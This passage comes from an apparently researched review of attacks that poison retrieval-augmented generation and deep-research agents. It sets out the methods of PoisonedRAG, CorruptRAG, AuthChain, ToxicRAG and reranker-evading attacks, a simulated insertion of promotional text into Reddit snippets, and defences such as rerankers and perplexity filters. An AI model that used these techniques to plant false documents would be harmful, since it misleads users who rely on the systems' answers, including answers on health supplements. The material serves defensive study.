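A more specific warning can make a model reject true statements as well as false ones. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted none of the false statements, down from 76%, but it also accepted none of the true ones. The note had little effect on Llama and phi4.

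Removing duplicates before the model sees them would avoid the problem. This would be trivial in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where the copies are exact, but it is harder on the web. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

Schuster and colleagues instead retrained a model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as the teacher, T, and trained a second copy, the student, S. Each training example had two versions: U, with each table shown once, and R, with one of them repeated. The training minimised

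L = λ · D(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + (1 − λ) · D(T(U) ‖ S(R))

T(U) is the pair of probabilities that the teacher gives to the two answers on prompt U, and the other terms are defined the same way. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The first term keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts as they were. The second pulls its answer to the repeated version towards the teacher's answer without repetition. With λ = 0.2, the second term counts four times as much as the first. A short final round of training used only the first term, to help preserve the original preferences.

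They tested the retrained model with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed table, the effect of repetition on the score fell from 45.9 points in the original model to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept 72.5% of it. When a government source conflicted with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

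The only sources in the training data were newspapers and private people, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the student had not seen. But the repeated tables were exact copies, so the result is weak evidence about reworded ones.

The experiment was also very unlike ordinary use. The information came in tidy tables, and the models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step or writing an explanation. None of them was a leading commercial model.

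### Relevance and the look of rigour

Using tables removed the effect of writing style. In an older experiment, reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) kept the style but hid the source. They collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without web addresses, and told it to use only those passages. A passage's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave that passage's answer.

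Making a passage more relevant to the question raised its win rate, even when the edit only added an opening line stating the passage's topic. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either made no difference or lowered the win rate. The effect of relevance helps attackers, because a passage that closely matches the question is also more likely to be retrieved. However, the models dated from 2023, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, already showed no link between similarity to the question and win rate.

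More recent models do respond to signs of rigour, but often without checking them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. The models mostly ignored a source that disagreed with the rest and gave only a number, but when that source also described a plausible method and gave statistics, it became the most influential of the four.

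Falsely precise statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid statistics did across the scenarios. One dissenter, for example, reported a margin of error dozens of times too small for its sample. All six models nearly always spotted the impossible margin when asked to review the claim by itself. In the group chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it only 12 to 29% of the time, and often followed the source anyway. Letting a model reason is therefore not enough to make it check its sources.

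Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist naming the exact errors to look for, and concluded that it produced "blanket skepticism". In their results, though, GPT-5.4's skepticism was somewhat selective. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenter), its score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. However, an operator would rarely know in advance which errors to list, and the checklist made two of the open-weight models trust the impossible statistics more.

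### Agents choosing between real sites

A model may have learned the reputations of real publishers and shops in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) showed 12 models equivalent articles, papers or products attributed to different sources and asked which was better. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on them. Some preferences were sensible. For example, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

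In a more realistic test, the models chose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling them not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias and sometimes strengthened it.

The models responded less consistently to follower counts than the models in Schuster and colleagues' test, and some favoured accounts with fewer followers. They also tended to treat similar-looking names and web addresses as the same source. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this, but did not test such an attack.

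In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They first identified the sites each model favoured when results met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

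The label itself partly caused the models' preferences. When the team swapped the sites' names and addresses but left the descriptions alone, every model chose the same item more often under the favoured label. Training can create such a preference. The team trained three small models on choices between products from made-up shops, where the better product carried one shop's label 80% of the time. When the products were equally good, the models then chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time.

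For most of the models tested with hidden labels, the web address accounted for over 80% of the labels' effect. This could matter for user-generated content, although Song and colleagues did not test it. Schuster and colleagues' tables named the individual user, which put the claim at a disadvantage, whereas a web address names the site first. A stranger's comment on a favoured site might therefore benefit from the site's reputation.

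## Experiments that plant false documents in a closed collection

In these experiments, researchers add false documents to a fixed collection and ask the system the questions those documents target. This tests both whether the retriever selects the false documents and how the model responds to them, whereas pasting a false passage into the prompt skips retrieval. The standard example is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Later attacks often reuse its test questions or its method of building passages.

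### A passage in two parts

The attacker chooses M questions and a wrong answer for each, then adds N false passages per question. If Γ is the full set of added passages, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) · Σ 1[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = aᵢ* ]

The sum runs over the M questions, where qᵢ is one question and aᵢ* is the wrong answer the attacker wants for it. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the system gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

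Maximising it directly is impractical. The usual technique would adjust the wording in small steps, using the generator's parameters to work out which changes help. Companies keep those parameters secret for models such as GPT-4, and the calculation would be expensive even with them. Zou and colleagues instead wrote a separate piece of text for each of their two conditions, retrieval and generation:

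d* = s ⊕ t

The symbol ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. Text t is meant to influence the generator, and s is meant to get the whole passage retrieved without weakening t's effect.

GPT-4 wrote about 30 words presenting the wrong answer as true. The researchers then showed a model that text alone and asked the question. If the model did not give the wrong answer, GPT-4 tried again. It needed between one and three attempts on average. For the question about OpenAI's chief executive, GPT-4 wrote a short news item about Tim Cook joining the company in 2024.

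The black-box attacker knows nothing about the retriever, so s is simply a copy of the question, the closest match there is. The white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and can do a proper search:

s = argmax σ(E(q), E(s′ ⊕ t))

Here s′ ranges over candidate texts, and argmax picks the one that makes the whole passage most similar to the question. The search starts from the question and swaps words one after another, which takes about 26 seconds per passage.

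### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues attacked three public collections. Natural Questions has 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA has 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and its questions require facts from more than one article. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent wrong answers. They planted five passages per question, the same number that the system retrieved.

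With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS MARCO. Across all eight generators, the success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Simpler attacks used only one part of the passage, either the question or the false text. On Natural Questions, the retriever always returned the passages that contained only the question, but these produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. The false text alone succeeded only 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of those passages. On HotpotQA, the false text alone succeeded every time.

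White-box access did not raise the attack's success rate with PaLM 2, which stayed at 97% on Natural Questions and fell from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps in the white-box version slightly damage the passage's meaning, and that the question copied into the black-box version may itself help to sway the generator.

A larger corpus did not stop the attack either. The team repeated it on 21 million passages from the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. A passage that opens with the user's exact question will outscore almost any ordinary text, whatever the size of the corpus.

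The number of passages matters much more. Because the team planted five passages and the system retrieved five, 96% of what the generator read on Natural Questions was planted text, and it usually received no true passage alongside the false ones. When the system retrieved 50 passages, of which about five were false, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions, which is far below 99% but high for text that made up a tenth of the evidence.

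### From five documents to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that attackers will rarely be able to outnumber the relevant passages as PoisonedRAG does. They checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved, so PoisonedRAG's five false passages would outnumber them. When the black-box version of PoisonedRAG was limited to one false passage per question, it succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on Natural Questions, depending on which of four GPT models answered.

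CorruptRAG plants a single passage that discredits the others by describing the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. This exploits a model's preference for newer information, which usually leads to correct answers. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can normally get it by asking the system beforehand.

CorruptRAG has two versions. AS fills in a fixed template. AK uses a language model to rewrite that text as ordinary prose, which is meant to also affect answers to questions related to the targeted one. On Natural Questions, AS succeeded 89% to 97% of the time and AK 85% to 95%. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 made little difference, presumably because the planted text is worded to make the model distrust any passage that contradicts it.

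AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Shot Dominance*, leaves out the copied question. They noticed that a single false document tends to influence the answer less than several true ones or the model's existing knowledge. In one example, a document naming Nagorno-Karabakh failed to change the answer when several others named Kosovo.

AuthChain starts by having a model list what the question asks for, the people or things it mentions, and how they are related. The model then writes a passage covering every item on the list, so that one document appears to settle a question that would normally require several. Another model checks the passage for gaps and identifies any changes needed. This revision process took 1.3 rounds on average. Finally, the attack adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

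Averaged over six generators, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek V3, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. These rates were 22 to 37 percentage points higher than those of PoisonedRAG with one passage. With GPT-4o on MS MARCO, the chain of evidence alone succeeded 54% of the time, the endorsement alone 47%, and the two together 84%.

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues measured how far endorsements can help false documents that are outnumbered by true ones. They mixed true and false documents for 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When three quarters of the documents were true, GPT-4o accepted the false answer 2.5% of the time. Adding endorsements and dates to the false documents raised this to 46.1%. Wan and colleagues had found that scientific references did not make 2023 models more likely to accept a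 passage, but those references made a passage look more respectable in general, while the endorsements in this test had an institution vouch for the exact answer in dispute.

AuthChain did worse against AstuteRAG, which compares the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge before answering. With GPT-4 as the generator, AuthChain's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 86% to 28%.

### ToxicRAG and the trouble with rankings

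*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, turns the false claim into a story. The planted document says that the old answer used to be accepted, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists institutions (up to 15 by default) that supposedly agree on the new one. If a test model shown the document does not repeat the wrong answer, the program revises the text up to twice, although most of the success came from the first draft.

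The paper also compares the attacks with one document each. The table gives success rates, in per cent, with Llama-3-8B as the generator.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 32 | 27 | 37 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47 | 43 | 28 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73 | 63 | 58 |
| AuthChain | 83 | 69 | 53 |
| ToxicRAG | 88 | 80 | 62 |

Attacks whose documents give a fuller account did better, even though the retriever did not rank those documents higher. On Natural Questions, a poisoned document (including any written for another question) ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. Once several passages reach the generator, their content seems to matter more than their order.

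The exact figures are less reliable. The Natural Questions experiment searched between 115 and 127 clean passages, rather than 2.7 million, alongside 100 poisoned documents, so the retriever had very little to choose from. HotpotQA had 200 clean passages and MS MARCO had 9,139. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not all have been tested on the same questions.

In the paper's follow-up tests, with what appears to be an identical setup, ToxicRAG scored 71% on Natural Questions and 70% on HotpotQA, compared with 88% and 80% in the main tests. The 17-point drop on Natural Questions is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain on that dataset. It is reasonable to conclude that elaborate false narratives work better than bare assertions, but not that ToxicRAG works better than AuthChain.

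### A reranker stops most of the older attacks

In all these experiments, the retriever alone selected what the generator would read. Many working systems add a reranker, and Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that it defeats many of the earlier attacks.

The team planted five poisoned documents per question. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and the reranker chose five of them for the generator. Operators commonly train a reranker further on their own material, so the team trained theirs on 1,000 extra questions to prefer correct passages over irrelevant ones. None of the training examples contained an attack. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for 500 other Natural Questions queries, with Llama3-8B as the generator and MiniLM, a small public model, as the reranker.

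| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded instruction | 67.2 | 2.4 |
| False text without the question | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6 | 34.8 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2 | 15.8 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8 | 3.0 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0 | 27.2 |

The 3.0% for CorruptRAG-AS is effectively zero, since the embedded-instruction attack scored 4.8% on MS MARCO without getting any passages through the reranker. Presumably Llama sometimes gives the attacker's wrong answer on its own. The system's accuracy under the CorruptRAG-AS attack also recovered from 4.2% to 36.6%, close to the 37.4% it reached with no attack. A second reranker, ELECTRA, gave similar results.

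Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference in how the retriever and the reranker process text. The retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors separately, so copying the question into a passage moves the passage's vector towards the question's, whatever else the passage contains. The reranker processes the question and the passage together and can relate every word of one to every word of the other. It can therefore detect that a copied question doesn't fit the text around it, or that the passage never answers the question in the way a good source would.

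The results in the table fit this account. CorruptRAG-AS, which uses fixed wording, almost never survived, while the same message in fluent prose survived fairly often. The false text that contained no copied question lost the least.

Before reranking, the team also appended the user's question to every candidate passage, clean or poisoned, which cancels the advantage poisoned passages gain by copying the question. An operator who only turns on a reranker might not do this. The published comparisons do not separate the effect of this step from that of the reranker, so an ordinary installation may be less well protected.

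### An attack built to pass the reranker

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for the systems they had just described. It keeps the copied question, but GPT-4o writes the rest of the planted text as a direct, confident and closely focused answer, the kind a reranker has learned to rank highly. The attack requires no access to the target system. On Natural Questions, with the MiniLM reranker and Llama3-8B, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the best older attack.

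A stronger version of the attack uses the reranker's parameters. It looks for places where adding or changing a single character raises the passage's score, tries combinations of these changes, and keeps the best one. This raised the success rate on Natural Questions to 72.2%, almost exactly what black-box PoisonedRAG achieved without a reranker. With one poisoned document instead of five, the attack still succeeded 58.6% of the time.

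Access to the reranker's parameters raised the success rate from 40.6% to 53.0% on MS MARCO but did not help on HotpotQA, where both versions succeeded about 73% of the time.

Attackers can download MiniLM, but they would not normally have a copy that an operator has trained further on private documents. The team partly addressed this by preparing passages against one reranker and testing them on the other. Passages tuned to MiniLM lost only 1.6 points on MS MARCO when tested on ELECTRA, while passages tuned to ELECTRA dropped from 58.2% to 39.4% when tested on MiniLM.

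The character changes affect only about 1% of the text on average, and Yang and colleagues describe the result as natural and readable. Their printed examples look less natural, with letters missing from some words and stray punctuation inside others. A human editor would probably notice these errors, and a spelling checker might too.

### Chunks, keywords and larger test sets

Like reranking, chunking is a routine step that the original experiments left out. Most systems cut long documents into chunks and retrieve the chunks separately. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier attacks often used datasets whose documents were so short that chunking made no difference.

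Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured what chunking does to a poisoned document with a "signal retention rate":

SRR = max σ(E(q), E(c)) / σ(E(q), E(d*))

The maximum is over the chunks c cut from the poisoned document d*. A value of 1 means the best chunk resembles the question as closely as the whole document did. In a test with 100 documents, PoisonedRAG's median fell to 0.32 at the smallest chunk size. Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk needs a value of about 0.70 to reliably pass a reranker.

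An attacker can respond by making every part of the document connect to the question and state the false answer. Nie and colleagues built such an attack and kept the median at 0.81. A short passage may avoid the problem altogether, since PoisonedRAG's usual text, 30 words plus a question, would fit inside a single chunk in many systems.

The attack's success also depends on the type of search. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested an attack that relies on a search returning two planted documents together. The collection held 67,941 documents from a security question-and-answer site. Vector search returned both planted documents in 38% of 50 attempts. Combining it with keyword search, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, cut this to zero. When the attack was adapted to both kinds of search, it succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. The attack failed in every configuration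 on a Wikipedia collection, so even without a defence, its success rate depends heavily on the other documents in the collection.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets and much less well on the expanded ones, though more elaborate systems, including agents and multi-turn chatbots, remained vulnerable.

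None of these components was designed to stop poisoning, and each loses some of its effect once an attacker plans for it, but they still make attacks harder. An attack's success rate against a bare retriever and generator therefore probably overstates how often it would succeed against a complete system, even one without a purpose-built detector.

### What the experiments take for granted

Besides assuming write access, most of these experiments let the attacker add a complete, free-standing passage. Even in the Wikipedia test, Zou and colleagues inserted their texts among the 21 million passages without editing any articles. A sentence added to a real article would share its 100-word passage with the surrounding text, and five consecutive passages opening with the same question would look very odd. The assumption suits a shared company folder better, since one employee can often add a whole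 document there.

The attacker also has to know the question, though its exact wording matters less. PoisonedRAG's passages were retrieved for only 0.3% of questions they were not written for, and in the black-box version they changed none of those answers. This makes the attack hard to notice, but every new target needs its own passages. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%, and AuthChain's success never fell by more than six points. Many valuable questions, such as who runs a company or how to reach its support line, are easy to guess.

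An ongoing conversation reduces the attack's success more. When Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related discussion before the target question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%. They suggest that the earlier discussion may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

Some attacks work even if the attacker doesn't know the question in advance. Yang and colleagues describe trigger-based attacks, which take effect whenever a chosen word or pattern appears in a query. Graph-based attacks plant false links in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as connections between entities, so that the system follows a wrong path to its answer.

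Nearly all the test questions have one short correct answer, which makes scoring easy. A program usually checks whether the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, so it can wrongly count replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues read the replies themselves, the black-box success rate with GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. A larger limitation is that Zou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both excluded open-ended questions, and Chang and colleagues list them as untested. The results are therefore weak evidence about requests for recommendations.

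The generators in these experiments are often small. ToxicRAG used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion. Without any attack or reranker, their Llama3-8B system answered only 33.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, so for most questions the false documents had no correct answer to displace. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a larger model was somewhat harder to attack. The version of their attack that needs no access to the reranker succeeded 67.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model and 46.8% against the 14-billion-parameter one.

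AuthChain succeeded at similar rates with small and large models on HotpotQA: 85% with Llama3-8B, 88% with GPT-4o and 87% with DeepSeek V3. A bigger model is therefore not a dependable defence. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, more recent commercial models repeated a lone false sentence almost every time, but they had no retrieved passages to compare it with.

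Current systems also tend to search several times before answering. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against an early agent of this kind, which alternated between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded on 72% of targets in Natural Questions, 58% in HotpotQA and 52% in MS MARCO, well below the rates for a single search. One likely reason is that the agent wrote its own search phrases, which were a weaker match for the copy of the user's question in the planted documents.

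## A simulated attack through edited Reddit and other user-written pages

Getting a new page to rank in a web search is hard, but adding a sentence to a page that already ranks well can be easy. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), of Cornell, tested such additions against deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. They used real search results and simulated only the edits, so they could measure exposure rather than assume it.

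### Why different questions lead to the same pages

An attacker cannot predict an agent's search queries, but only has to find a page that appears repeatedly across different searches on the same topic. A limited number of prominent pages explain how to cancel Xfinity, an American internet service, for example, so a search engine will return some of them however the agent phrases the search.

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two different questions on the same topic. For a set of questions T and a page u, let

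n(u) = Σ 1[ u ∈ R(q) ]

The sum is over the questions q in T, and R(q) here is everything the agent retrieves in all its searches for q. The page u is recurring if n(u) ≥ 2.

The team used 176 questions, made up of 16 basic questions and ten rewordings of each by GPT-5.1. They covered 11 topics, including roadside assistance, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and brunch in Detroit. Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, researched the questions through an interface to Google's search results, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

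Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and more than half of those came from Reddit. Each agent had recurring user-generated pages on at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM, which retrieves the most pages per question, had 163 such pages, Co-STORM had 54 and OmniThink had 40. OmniThink retrieved the same video, a comparison of two vacuum cleaners, for all 11 questions on that topic. Of Co-STORM's 54 pages, 37 also recurred for STORM, so a single edit could affect users of both.

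The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Xfinity but only one on weight-loss supplements. The team suggests that other sources, such as health authorities, dominate the results for supplements.

Some of this overlap comes from the experiment's design, because ten rewordings of one request are bound to produce similar searches. The result shows that an attacker can largely ignore how a question is worded, but not that one page would come up in searches across a broad subject.

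### Altering a search result on its way to the agent

For each agent and topic, the team picked the user-generated page that came up most often in normal runs. They then placed a small program between the agent and the search service. Whenever the target page appeared in the results, the program added a short promotional text to the page's text before passing the results to the agent. The team never posted the text on a live site because they considered it unethical to pollute pages that other people read.

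The planted text recommended an invented product or service, such as a dating app called SilverPath or a service called CancelEase that supposedly helps people leave Xfinity. GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph of praise, reworked it to match the topic's questions and cut it to about 13 words. Because these names don't exist elsewhere, if a report mentions one, it almost certainly came from the planted text.

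This set-up favours the attacker in some respects. GPT-4o-mini saw 80% of a topic's questions while reworking the text, and the main results combine those questions with the rest. This may not matter much, since a marketer could guess most of the questions.

The position of the added words is a bigger concern. Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its pages, so these agents normally get only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. Zhang and colleagues added their 13 words to that snippet. On the live web, the search engine chooses which part of a page to display and could easily leave out a new comment far down a thread. They call their placement conservative because the added text came last, but in the snippet test the agent received that text every time the page appeared in its results.

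### From exposure to a name in the report

The table gives the results, in per cent, when one page per topic carried the planted text.

| Agent | Exposure | Page cited | Name mentioned | Name mentioned, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

For Co-STORM, exposure times the mention rate given exposure is

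0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

so the invented name appeared in about 31% of reports. Across the three agents, the altered page reached the model in 57% to 76% of runs, and the name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

The figures of 38% to 51% in the last column are mention rates given exposure, but the study's abstract presents them as the share of reports that cited the planted text. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats them as citation rates, so readers may well see the incorrect version first.

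The percentages also cannot be shares of all 176 questions, at least for Co-STORM. With 176 runs, 106 exposures would be 60.2% and 107 would be 60.8%, so 60.6% must come from a different total. The team probably left out questions with no page to alter. Co-STORM, for instance, had no recurring user-generated page on weight-loss supplements. If so, the rates describe topics that an attacker would choose to target, and they would be lower across all 176 questions.

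Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that exposure is the bottleneck holds for its citations. The conclusion does not hold for mentions of the name, which Co-STORM left out of about half the reports in which it could have appeared. The other two agents left it out slightly more often.

The agents handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM, which simulates a conversation between several agents, adds every snippet to its notes, and its "citations" seem to count the snippets added to those notes. STORM researches a question from three perspectives, and not all of them use the planted text. OmniThink splits the retrieved text into chunks and gives the generator only the three most similar to each section of the report, so it often leaves out the planted text.

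Altering three pages per topic raised the mention rates to between 33% and 46%. When the team altered every retrieved page from a chosen subreddit (one of Reddit's communities) or a similar section of another site, STORM's mention rate rose to 51%, but OmniThink's fell to 20% even though exposure reached 86%.

Some products were easier to promote than others. Once exposed, the agents mentioned the fake roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but the fake cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The team guesses that an unfamiliar roadside-assistance company fits naturally into a list of local options, whereas models treat an unfamiliar coin more cautiously. These rates come from small samples, as most topics had only 11 questions.

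Longer texts also led to more mentions of the fake service. On the Xfinity topic, Co-STORM mentioned it in 15% of exposed runs when the text was about 8 words long, 72% at 13 words and 100% at 21. In the main experiment, the rate was only 41% for a text of about 13 words on the same topic, so none of these figures is precise.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman suggested that so few words are enough because a short text that closely resembles the question is especially convincing to a model. This fits with what Wan and colleagues found, that relevance made 2023 models more likely to accept a passage. But the Cornell experiments varied the text's length, not its similarity to the question, so they do not test the idea.

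Zhang told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. The study did not test this claim, because it never placed the same text on two kinds of site. However, most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government sources.

### Whole threads instead of snippets

A commercial agent may be able to read a complete Reddit thread. To imitate this, the team fetched full threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words to the end of each. This test does not depend on what the search engine displays, but the planted text is diluted by the rest of the thread, typically about 1,000 words, and by everything else the agent reads. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved text.

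With three altered threads per topic, the invented name appeared in 18.8% of Co-STORM's reports, 30.7% of STORM's and 18.3% of OmniThink's. The abstract describes this result as the poisoning of an entire subreddit, and again presents mention rates after exposure as citation rates.

Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with the snippet test that altered one page, and find little change for Co-STORM. The snippet test that altered three pages is a fairer comparison. Compared with that test, the mention rate given exposure fell for every agent, from 61.9% to 52.5% for Co-STORM, from 52.4% to 40.6% for STORM and from 41.7% to 29.7% for OmniThink. The surrounding discussion therefore weakened the attack somewhat, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

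### Questions about unproven supplements

The original topics included supplements for building muscle and losing weight, but the attack barely reached the agents on those topics. The team returned to supplements after moderators of supplement communities said that companies were already trying this kind of attack, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

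This time the questions were about substances with little or no good evidence behind them, many of them peptides sold for recovery or longevity. The team collected Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take something, and used a model to turn each post into a single question, for a total of 460. They ran these questions through Co-STORM with snippets altered to include text that read like a user's own experience and favoured a compound that does not exist.

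The text reached the model in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%), and the invented compound appeared in 46 reports (10%). When the model received the text, it mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to Co-STORM's rate on the other topics. The overall rate was lower because the questions varied far more, so fewer led to an altered page.

A 10% rate is still serious for advice about what to swallow or inject. It may overestimate the rate for supplement questions in general, since questions adapted from Reddit posts are especially likely to lead back to Reddit. Some mentions also stop short of a recommendation. In the team's printed example, the report says that some users switched to the fake substance after finding the original ineffective. This is milder than advising the reader to take it but could easily have the same effect.

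### OpenAI's and Google's agents

The team also asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the 176 questions, but did not attack either product. Both search on the companies' own servers, where an outsider cannot alter the results, so an attack would have required posting false recommendations on real sites.

User-generated pages accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations in Gemini's reports (12.1%), but only 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question on the same topic, and each of the 11 topics had at least one such page. It cited one YouTube video, about cancelling Xfinity, for 19 questions.

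Zhang and colleagues infer that Gemini is probably also vulnerable. Its citations show that it reads pages strangers can write to, and that some of those pages recur. But they do not show whether Gemini would repeat 13 planted words, because it may filter or weigh its sources in ways outsiders cannot see. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI's figure is low because its agent avoids Reddit or because it reads Reddit but cites something else.

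Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for research agents and similar systems. They found none that had poisoned a commercial deep-research product and traced the effect through to the finished report.

### Does blocking user-generated pages make reports worse?

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. The team blocked eight sites (Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora) and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The agent retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search more to make up for the missing pages. Its reports shrank from 547 words to 514.

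A small language model trained to grade text scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The team also measured how varied the sources were:

diversity = 1 − average σ(E(dᵢ), E(dⱼ))

The average runs over pairs of sources, and σ is again the cosine similarity of their vectors. Diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

The abstract nevertheless says that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports". A drop of 0.04 on a five-point scale is weak support for that claim. The authors reply that their measures are insensitive, because the grades mostly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini writes and the diversity score misses much of what makes first-hand accounts distinctive. Both points are reasonable, but insensitive measures cannot show whether quality fell. Luo and colleagues repeat the objection that blocking loses people's genuine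 experience, again without measuring the loss.

How much a report loses by leaving out user-written pages probably depends on the question. Someone asking how to cancel a subscription may learn more from a customer who has done it than from the company's help page, but there are plenty of professional reviews of antivirus software. To measure the loss, researchers would need people to judge whether the reports on each topic are correct and useful. OpenAI's agent already cites almost no user-generated pages, but the study did not grade its reports.

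Blocking also keeps out only the edits made on the eight listed sites, and people can write on many others. Several of the team's sample reports on Xfinity cite the company's own customer forum, which was not on the list.

### Screening the text and comparing the reports

A model could instead check each snippet for signs of manipulation. The researchers estimated how many extra model calls this would take, but not how well it would work. Checking only user-generated snippets would increase the number of calls by 7% to 11%, and checking everything would increase it by 33% to 61%. The smaller increase seems acceptable if the check is accurate. The researchers doubt it would be accurate, because an honest user who recommends a restaurant writes much the same sentence as a paid one. Training a classifier would require labelled examples of planted text, which they say do not yet exist.

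The team did test filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here w₁ to wₙ are the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gives each token, given those before it. Attacks that swap words to get a passage retrieved can produce garbled text with high perplexity, so a filter can discard the passages that have the highest perplexity.

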